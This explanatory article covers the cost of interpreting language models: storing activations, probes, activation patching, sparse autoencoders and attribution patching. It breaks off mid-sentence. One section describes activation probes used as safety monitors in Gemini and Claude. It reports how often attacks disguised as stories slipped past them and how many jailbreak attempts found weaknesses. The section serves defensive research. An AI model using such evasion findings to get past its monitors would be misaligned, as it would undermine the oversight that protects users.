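# The computing cost of interpreting large language models, and what cheaper compressed representations keep and lose

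## Activations and the tools that read them

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The result depends on billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic training process sets these numbers, so the people who build a model cannot simply look up how it arrives at a given answer. Interpretability research tries to explain how it does. Its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reconstruct the computation step by step, a bit like a programmer working out a program's source code from the compiled file.

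Researchers interpret a language model by studying its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The model produces new activations for every text, although its weights stay fixed after training. Collecting and analysing so many numbers can take more computing than many research groups have, so there is interest in compressed representations, which describe the full activations using fewer numbers, fewer bits or a smaller description.

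### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode described how one of them, Gemma 2 2B, processes the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which should continue with "Austin". Gemma 2 2B is a small model whose weights Google publishes. Lindsey and colleagues call it relatively weak, and it is now old too, but researchers in this field still use it widely, partly because anyone can download it and partly because so many tools already exist for it. The experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) also use it.

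A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries. Common words usually make one token each. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called the embedding. This list has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, 3,584 in the 9B model and 4,608 in the 27B model, where B stands for billions of parameters (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

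The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 26 in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each taking information from the lists of earlier tokens and putting it into the list of the current one. Without attention, no information about Dallas could reach the last word, "in", where the model produces its answer. The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix to get a longer list, whose entries are the neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length.

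Both blocks add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x for a token's list at the start of a layer:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block also draws on the lists of numbers for the earlier tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Every layer takes this total as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the total is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total at the final token into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

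An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one place, called a site. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of interpretability tools for Gemma 2, uses three sites in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. Recording only the residual stream for the eight-word Dallas sentence would produce 8 × 26 = 208 activations, or 479,232 numbers.

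### Why the numbers are hard to read

There is little reason to expect any one of those numbers in the residual stream to stand for Texas. Every block reads and writes the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole 2,304-dimensional space and rotate all the matrices to match. This would change the individual entries but leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

Neurons are more promising because the MLP block applies its non-linear function to each one separately, and researchers started with them. They soon found neurons that are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it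 is active.

Superposition is the usual explanation for why neurons are polysemantic. A model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space, spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. In 2,304 dimensions, at most 2,304 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the crowding by noting that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents it as one, but much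 of the work on activations starts from it.

### Probes and patches

Suppose a researcher suspects that Gemma 2 2B gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. One way to check is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from activations. The researcher writes a few hundred sentences about cities in different states, labels each with its state, runs them through the model, and saves the residual stream at the last token after, say, layer 12. The probe itself can be as simple as

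ŷ = softmax(Wz)

where z is the saved activation, W is a matrix with one row per state, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the probe picks the right state for cities that its training sentences did not include, the information is there at that site. Repeating this at every layer shows where the state is easiest to read. According to Lindsey and colleagues, researchers have used probes to find representations of honesty, of coordinates in space and time, and of the state of play in games. The weakness of the method, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, stress, is that information can be readable without being used. The state might sit in the activation and have no effect on the answer at all.

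Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the model's output. The researcher runs the Dallas sentence and saves its activations, then runs the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, so that the answer should be Sacramento. During this second run, the researcher replaces one activation with its saved Dallas counterpart. If the output shifts towards Austin, the answer depends on something in that activation. In a well-known experiment of this type, published in 2022 and retold by Zhang and colleagues, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the probability of "Seattle", the city it stands in, fall sharply. They then restored the clean activations one at a time to see which ones raised it again. The activations that stood out were those of MLP blocks in early layers at the words "Space Needle" and attention blocks in late layers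 at the final token. The model seems to retrieve the fact at the subject and then carry it to the final token, where it predicts the city.

Every patch takes its own forward pass, and the number of candidate activations is large, so researchers often settle for an estimate. Attribution patching approximates the effect of a patch as

effect ≈ (a_Dallas − a_Oakland) · ∂R/∂a

Here R is the quantity being measured, such as the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento", and ∂R/∂a is the gradient, which measures how much R changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass, a run through the model in reverse, supplies the gradients for all sites at once. The estimate assumes that R changes linearly with the activation. Where it doesn't, the ranking of sites can be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues advise confirming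 the top candidates with real patches.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches test a guess that the researcher already has. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, needs no guess. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, an encoder and a decoder do the work:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

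x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds an offset, and the function σ then sets every result below a threshold to zero. This leaves f(x), a list much longer than x and almost entirely zeros. Each entry of f(x) is a latent. Each latent has its own direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds them all up (plus another offset) to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation. Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds over billions of tokens to make this loss small:

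L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is there to keep the reconstruction close to the original. The term ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the latents that are not zero, and λ is the price of each. As Shu and colleagues explain, without such a price the network could reproduce its input without separating anything, and with too high a price it throws information away. (Older SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' values, where Gemma Scope penalises their number. Another design, TopK, keeps the K largest latents and drops the rest.)

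The number of latents is the dictionary's width. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B range in width from 16,384, about seven times the length of the activation, to roughly a million. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Many papers call latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues keep that word for the concepts the model is thought to represent, because a dictionary is not guaranteed to have found them.

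To learn what a latent responds to, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. Shu and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, a latent for the idea that humans have flaws. One sentence that activates it describes a father who wasn't perfect but loved his children. In the Dallas case, a researcher would look for latents that activate on text about Texas. Google has since published Gemma Scope 2, a successor to Gemma Scope that covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

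### Circuits

A list of active latents doesn't show how one leads to another. A circuit is a set of model parts, such as attention heads, neurons or latents, and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. It is hard to build circuits from SAE latents, because an SAE reconstructs an activation without modelling how the layer computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using sparse latents in between, so it can stand in for the block. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that circuits become much simpler with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

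Their procedure works on one prompt at a time. They replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and add whatever it gets wrong back in as separate error terms, so that the final output matches the original model exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each head draws from each token, at their values in the real run. With that done, the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product,

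A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source latent and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from source to target. Drawing all these effects as arrows gives an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

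For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for Texas, which fed latents that promote the word "Austin". They also found shortcuts that ran straight from Dallas to Austin, so the researcher's guess was right but incomplete. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) used a different method, attribution patching, to select 50 nodes for a similar Dallas prompt, with a prompt about Paris as the contrast. It then merged the nodes into seven groups.

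An attribution graph describes a single prompt. It can trace how the model got to Austin, but it doesn't show how the model stores facts about capitals in general. Because the attention patterns are frozen, it also doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. The transcoder may reach the same output by a different route than the model does, so Ameisen and colleagues check the graph with interventions on the original model.

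### What the work uses up

Researchers count computation in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations such as a multiplication or an addition. Forward passes, backward passes and dictionary training consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so the number of FLOPs grows with model size, dictionary width and the number of tokens.

Memory, unlike computing time, is a hard limit. The accelerators that run these models, GPUs or Google's TPUs, have to hold the weights and everything the experiment adds to them, and if it doesn't all fit, waiting longer won't help. Google estimates that loading Gemma 4 31B takes about 70 gigabytes of memory, or 17.5 with the weights in a coarser format. Memory also limits the size of graphs, which is part of the reason *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced connections from only the 7,500 most influential latents.

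Disk space matters because activations are much larger than text. A token takes up a few bytes, while its activation at one site in Gemma 2 2B takes up 9,216 bytes at 32 bits per number. Researchers can avoid storing activations by running the model again each time, but this uses more FLOPs. An SAE is a shallow network that processes data quickly, so reading stored activations from a slow disk can leave an expensive chip idle. Cloud providers also charge for moving data out of their storage.

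Interpreting a model also takes people's time, which faster chips don't directly reduce. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the same method to a Gemma 3 model that handles both images and text, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

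Researchers can reduce the computation needed for every one of these. They can store each number in fewer bits, keep only some of the numbers, train one dictionary instead of twenty-six, or reuse an existing dictionary made for a related model. All of these methods change what they see. The Texas step might disappear, or a step might appear that the model never takes. Which of these reductions can researchers make without changing their conclusions?

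## The cost of collecting and storing activations

Training a dictionary takes activations from billions of tokens. Working out how much disk space they need is simple multiplication:

bytes = tokens × numbers per activation × bytes per number × sites

Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries on 4 to 16 billion tokens each and stored every number in 32 bits, or 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens and the residual stream after one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this gives

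8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 × 1 ≈ 115 trillion bytes

which is about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte, TiB, is 2⁴⁰ bytes, roughly 10% more than a terabyte). The text itself would fit in 32 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token.

Gemma Scope covers three sites per layer, for a total of 126 sites in the 9B model and 78 in the 2B. If every activation were as long as its model's residual stream, storing the activations for 8 billion tokens would take about 18 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each). Lieberum and colleagues estimate about 17. They saved about 20 PiB because some dictionaries needed 16 billion tokens, a few were for the 27B model, and they kept some tokens in reserve. They compare this amount to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

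In its announcement of the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. The company gives no breakdown, so some of this may not be activations, but the project's scope explains much of the growth. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists dictionaries for three sites in every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of its 27B model. The team also adapted the dictionaries to the chat versions of the models, which meant collecting new activations from chat responses. Some of the new dictionaries span several layers, so training them requires an activation from each of those layers for every token.

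### Storing activations or computing them again

The alternative to storage is to run the model again for each dictionary and throw the activations away after use. Suppose it costs G to generate the activations once and S to store them, and a team trains k dictionaries on them, one after another. Leaving out the cost of training the dictionaries, which is the same either way:

computing again: k × G

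storing: G + S

Storing activations is cheaper than regenerating them when (k − 1) × G is more than S, where k is the number of dictionaries trained on them, G is the cost of generating them once, and S is the cost of storing them. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. On that estimate, storage is cheaper as soon as a second dictionary is trained on the same activations. Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries in its main release, and more than 2,000 counting versions with different L0, so the team reused each set of activations many times. Storage also let them change one setting and retrain whenever they liked.

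Their estimate is based on Google's own infrastructure, and they say the exact numbers will vary but expect the relationship to hold in general. It probably holds better for large models than for small ones. Gemma 2 9B needs about 3.5 times as much computing per token as the 2B model, but its activations are only 1.6 times as long, so G grows faster than S.

According to Lieberum and colleagues, generating activations during training may be better than storing them if a team lacks the disk space, if its disks are too slow, or if it knows all its settings in advance and can train all the dictionaries side by side while the model runs once. For a university group, disk space is likely to be the deciding factor. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, supports both methods because storing activations is more efficient once training reuses them several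 times, but typically takes several terabytes.

### Reading them back fast enough

The disk speed needed to train an SAE depends on how quickly training processes each batch. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B takes up 59 megabytes. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the time per batch to 45 milliseconds for a dictionary with 131,000 latents, using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. That requires reading 1.3 gigabytes per second, several times what one hard drive can deliver. This rate is consistent with their statement that training a single SAE on this model takes more than 1 GiB/s of disk reads. At this speed, training on all 8 billion activations, which take up 100 TiB, takes about a day.

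Training several dictionaries at once multiplies the amount of data read from disk, unless the training jobs share those reads. Lieberum and colleagues therefore put servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads its own slice of the data and keeps a buffer of batches in memory, and all the jobs for the same site in the model take their batches from these buffers. If a job crashes or falls behind, the servers go through the data again and supply the batches it missed. The dictionaries therefore don't all see the same data in the same order, but the team found the gain in speed well worth this drawback.

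The activations also need shuffling, because activations from the same text resemble each other. Shuffling 100 TiB perfectly would be a big job, so the team shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. They suspect that a perfect shuffle wouldn't help much, but they didn't check this systematically.

With small models, reading activations does not slow training. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained dictionaries on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, on a computer with an Apple M5 chip. The loader could supply 383,000 activations per second, and training used about 10,000.

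### Storing less

The first factor in the formula is the number of tokens, and a team can reduce it by training the dictionary on the same activations more than once. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the length of training fixed and varied how many different activations it included, from all new ones to a small set repeated 128 times. Most of their experiments used layer 15 of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers per activation at 2 bytes each. The longest runs used 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, which would take up 9.54 TiB if all were different. For a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, 20 million activations repeated 64 times were enough to bring the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses, within half a percentage point of the best run. Those 20 million activations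 take up only 153 GiB. Wider dictionaries needed more distinct activations, and with 128,000 latents the smallest sufficient set was 160 million, or 1.19 TiB.

Reusing activations saves computing too, because the model only has to process the tokens in the smaller set. If training shows the dictionary N activations of which U are different, and each costs c_model to generate and c_dict to train on, then generating every activation afresh costs more by a factor of

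N(c_model + c_dict) / (U·c_model + N·c_dict)

This factor is close to N/U, or 64 in the example above, when running the model takes far more compute than training the dictionary. When training the dictionary takes more compute, the factor is close to 1 and repetition saves little besides disk space. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

How safe is this? Repetition cannot teach a dictionary about a concept that never occurs in the stored set. If activations were independent of each other, a concept present at a fraction p of tokens would be missing from a set of U activations with probability

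(1 − p)^U

A set of 20 million activations has about a 14% chance of missing a concept that turns up once in 10 million tokens, and otherwise usually contains only a few examples of it. A set of 1.28 billion would almost certainly contain the concept, about 128 times over. Unexplained variance is an average over all tokens, so missing such a rare concept would barely change it. Koriagin and colleagues also measured how well a language model could explain what the latents respond to. For a dictionary with 32,000 latents, this score levelled off at 160 million activations, compared with 40 million for reconstruction, though the score improved only slightly between those points. They trained each setting only once. A small set used repeatedly seems adequate for a general picture of a layer, but there is less reason to trust it for finding rare concepts.

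Using fewer bytes per activation also reduces storage. An activation from GPT-2 small takes up 3,072 bytes at 32 bits per number, 1,536 at 16 bits and 388 at 4 bits. Many models compute in a 16-bit format, so storing their activations in that format loses nothing. Using fewer bits is riskier. Yeung found that the crudest 4-bit rounding changed more latents than starting training from a different random seed did. *CLT-Forge* reports that storing 8-bit numbers and then applying ordinary lossless compression cuts storage by a factor of up to 3.6. A team that already has a dictionary can also store only the latents that are active on each token, which take much less space than the activation.

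### Three billion activations from Kimi K2

Extracting activations from the largest open models at a reasonable speed is already hard. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model. Goodfire wanted the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens, which came to about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. At 100 tokens per second, the speed Goodfire uses to illustrate a naive approach, collecting the activations would have taken about a year.

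Companies that offer models to many users run them on inference servers, programs written to get as much work as possible out of each GPU. SGLang and vLLM are two of the leading open-source ones, and Goodfire modified SGLang. These programs are fast partly because they rearrange the work, which makes the activations hard to find. They join tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and run them through the model together, so the activations come out as a single block that doesn't show where each text starts. They also split long texts into chunks and process these in separate forward passes, so the activations for one document arrive in pieces. Kimi K2 is also too big for one GPU, so Goodfire spread it over eight, each of which holds a slice of the weights and computes part of each result. Code that copies the data on each GPU may collect eight fragments or eight identical copies.

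Goodfire's pipeline works as follows.

1. Goodfire prepares all the texts beforehand, including any that the model itself has to write. During collection the model only reads, which it can do for many tokens in parallel. Writing would be much slower, since every new token needs its own forward pass.
2. The program captures the residual stream just after the model adds the MLP block's output. At this point the eight GPUs have combined their partial results, so the complete activation is available without any assembly.
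3. The GPU copies the activation to a reserved area of its own memory and carries on with the forward pass. The program puts a small record in a queue, which says where the copy is and which text it came from, and includes a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
4. A separate thread on the CPU waits for the signal and then moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
5. Another thread cuts the merged block back into individual texts, works out where each token stood in its document, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

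With this asynchronous copying, the GPU doesn't wait for main memory or the disk, which are both much slower than its own memory. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. At that rate, one node would need about 60 hours for 3 billion tokens, and ten nodes took six hours. Goodfire says a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, which would make the pipeline nearly 30 times faster, but it doesn't describe that approach in detail.

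### What asynchronous copying can and cannot hide

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports more careful measurements of DMI-Lib, a general-purpose library built on the same principle. It compares DMI-Lib with hooks, the usual way to read activations in PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write their models. A hook is a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen part, and it typically makes the GPU wait while the data is copied out. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, hooks more than doubled the time for a forward pass over a batch of texts, while DMI-Lib added 1.4%. When activations were read from larger models at seven sites per layer, hooks slowed whole runs by 34% to 60%, and DMI-Lib by 0.4% to 6.8%.

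Inference software often records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it. Hooks interrupt this replay, in addition to causing waits for data. When Yu and colleagues removed the GPU-side buffer from their own library, forward passes over existing text took 22% longer than normal, and nearly all of the extra time went on computation rather than moving data. No copying method can capture some values without changes to the low-level code. For example, fast attention routines compute the attention pattern in small pieces and never store all of it.

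Even a moderately efficient capture tool is much faster than the older ones. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for vLLM, uses the server's records to tell which tokens belong to which request. When several GPUs hold the same activation, it copies from only one. Its developers tested it by having a 30-billion-parameter model write 1,000 responses. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without capture, but 8 times faster than the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library and 45 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular interpretability tool. The developers had tuned it on the same computers, so these ratios may overstate its speed. They expect an upcoming version of a rival tool, nnsight, to be about as fast on one machine.

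vLLM itself can now save activations too. The method that Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes is a neat one: vLLM passes the activations to a dummy second model, which computes nothing and simply puts them in the memory that vLLM already manages for each request. The existing code then keeps track of merged and split texts. The first version still made the server wait while it wrote to disk. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a comparison by the developers of DMI-Lib, found that vLLM's method slowed the reading of text by 20% to 42%, against 2% to 14% for their own, even without counting the cost of permanent storage.

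The speed of the link between the GPU and main memory limits asynchronous copying. Replacing the number of tokens in the storage formula with tokens per second gives the load on this link. Goodfire copied a single site at 14,000 tokens per second, which comes to about 150 megabytes per second per node after compression, a small load for a link that can carry tens of gigabytes per second. Yu and colleagues captured 325 sites at once, including attention patterns, which have a number for every pair of tokens in every head. Their runs took seven to eight times as long as normal, not much better than the nine times they measured with hooks, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

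The remaining options are to capture fewer sites or skip some texts. Skipping texts cut the extra time in one test from 692% to 56%. This does little harm when training a dictionary, because other texts can usually replace the skipped ones. A researcher who needs every site for a particular set of prompts can't use either option and has to accept the slower run.

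## The cost of probes and of causal experiments

Many questions about a model can be answered with far fewer activations than it takes to train a dictionary. For example, a probe trained on a few hundred labelled sentences can show whether Gemma 2 2B represents Texas after layer 12. Showing that the model uses this information to produce the answer "Austin" requires interventions, which can take millions of runs.

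A linear probe for a yes-or-no question has one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, that makes 2,305 parameters. Applying the probe to one token takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, or about 4,600 FLOPs. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOPs per token for every parameter of the model, so Gemma 2 2B needs at least 4 billion, nearly a million times as many as the probe. Training the probe with a thousand passes over 300 saved activations takes about 3 billion FLOPs, less than the model uses to process a single token.

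Nearly all the computing in a probing study goes into running the model over the labelled texts, and one run can supply activations for probes at every layer. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the number of texts at only tens to hundreds, and mentions earlier probes for truthfulness that were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. Developers usually have another language model write the examples, because labelled conversations are scarce for the things they most want to detect.

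### Probes as monitors

A model already computes its activations when it answers a user, so running a probe on them adds almost no computation. This makes probes attractive for spotting misuse. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every conversation, which can double the computation if it is as capable as the first.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on one layer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do real harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or retrained for the same job, and used around a millionth of the computing. Their average AUROC was above 0.91, meaning that, on average, they scored a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above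 a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time.

Despite that average, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless ones, while the best language model caught 55%. Single words could also cause errors. The probe rated a question about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance, and with more of them the probes outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

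Google DeepMind has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. A simple probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, presumably because a short harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. A cheaper fix was to average over ten tokens at a time and take the highest average. This probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the attacks in long ones.

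The probe's overall error was 2.64%, on a scale that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, had an error of 2.04% and the smaller Flash Lite 3.71%, at more than 10,000 times the probe's cost. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

A developer can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their probe and Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error, though the error bars overlap.

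Anthropic uses a cascade to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attached a linear probe to all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimate that a similar probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would take a few hundred thousand FLOPs per token, while even a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take 8 billion. In Anthropic's cascade, conversations with a high probe score go on to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. In a month's trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. This is consistent with *next generation constitutional classifiers*, where Anthropic says the old system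 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and the new one adds about 1%.

The system that used less compute was also harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. This seems to be partly because the probe and the language model make different mistakes. In tests on stored attacks, combining them worked better than combining two language models. The probe alone was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

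*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the original activations hold information that can't be recovered from the text. Its monitors were trained to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some had access to the model's computations from the original run, while others had only those from a new run of the same model over a paraphrased or reformatted transcript. Access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. These monitors were small trainable additions throughout the model, so linear probes may behave differently. But if the result carries over to them, the main advantage of reading activations during the original run is that it saves the computation of another forward pass.

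Many monitors can also share one set of activations. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers on SAE latents at once while keeping 97–98% of the server's normal speed.

### Counting the runs

According to *PatchLens* (2026), a single patch takes three forward passes, one for each of the two prompts and one for the patch itself. The first two runs can be reused, so each further patch takes only one more pass.

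Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with 16 attention heads each. Patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes

42 × 16 × 100 = 67,200

forward passes for one pair of prompts. The total depends heavily on what counts as a part:

| Parts of Gemma 2 9B | Parts per layer | Forward passes for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 1 | 4,200 |
| Attention heads | 16 | 67,200 |
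| Latents active in either prompt, at an L0 of 50 | up to 100 | up to 420,000 |
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 60 million |
| All latents, one dictionary of width 16,384 per layer | 16,384 | 69 million |

A GPU that sustains 100 trillion FLOPs per second would need about 20 minutes to patch the heads and over 12 days to patch the neurons. Reusing the results from the layers below each patch, which the patch doesn't affect, can save around half of this time. There are more latents than neurons, but a latent that is zero in both prompts has nothing to patch, so the compute needed for latents depends on L0 and hardly at all on the width of the dictionary. It is still about six times the compute needed for heads.

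The computation grows quickly with prompt length and model size. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, an older Google DeepMind model. One pair of prompts is rarely enough, because a result might depend on the wording. Patching the heads of Gemma 2 9B for 1,200 pairs requires processing about 8 billion tokens, as many as it took to train a typical Gemma Scope dictionary.

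Researchers can limit the computation that exact patching requires by patching large parts of the model. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports patching only three parts per layer (the attention block, the MLP block and the residual stream) for 215 cases in models of four sizes. This took between a few hours and about a day per model on a single GPU, even though the model had to generate a whole answer after every patch. The results identify which layer matters, but not which of its heads or neurons do.

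### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. Let a be a part's activation in the Oakland run from earlier, and δ the difference between its Dallas and Oakland values. A real patch measures

Δ = R(a + δ) − R(a)

where R is again the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". A Taylor expansion around a gives

Δ = δ · ∇R + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇R is the gradient of R at a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes at most about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to three or four forward passes, compared with 67,200 for the real patches. Attribution patching also takes about the same amount of compute for 14,336 neurons per layer as for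 16 heads.

Edge attribution patching applies this idea to the connections between parts. Because the residual stream is a sum, a change in one head's output also changes the input of every later part. Multiplying that change by the gradient at a later part's input gives a score for the connection. The 672 heads and 42 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 9B form roughly 250,000 pairs, and the same three passes provide the changes and gradients needed to score them all.

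### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attention often breaks the assumption that R changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first gets 99.9% because its score is 7 points higher. A patch that lowers this score by 10 points would cut the share to about 5%. But near 99.9%, the share barely changes with the score, so the gradient predicts a drop of less than one percentage point, and attribution patching greatly underestimates the patch's effect.

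Effects that partly cancel cause a different problem, because a modest error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, a head might raise the score of "Austin" by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.1, and the head looks a tenth as important as it is.

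Both problems hide parts that matter. This is worse than exaggerating an effect, since a researcher who checks the top of the list with real patches will catch the exaggerations and never look at the parts further down. Kramár and colleagues therefore proposed AtP*, which adds two repairs:

1. For the queries and keys, the lists of numbers that a head compares to decide where to attend, AtP* recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. This costs less than two extra forward passes.
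2. To separate effects that cancel, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. That means 42 extra backward passes for Gemma 2 9B, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the important parts with less computation than every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of parts together, and AtP* found some that plain patching had missed. The second repair helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. To check for effects that remain hidden, they suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked parts and calculating an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

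Integrated gradients deal with curvature more directly. The exact effect of a patch equals

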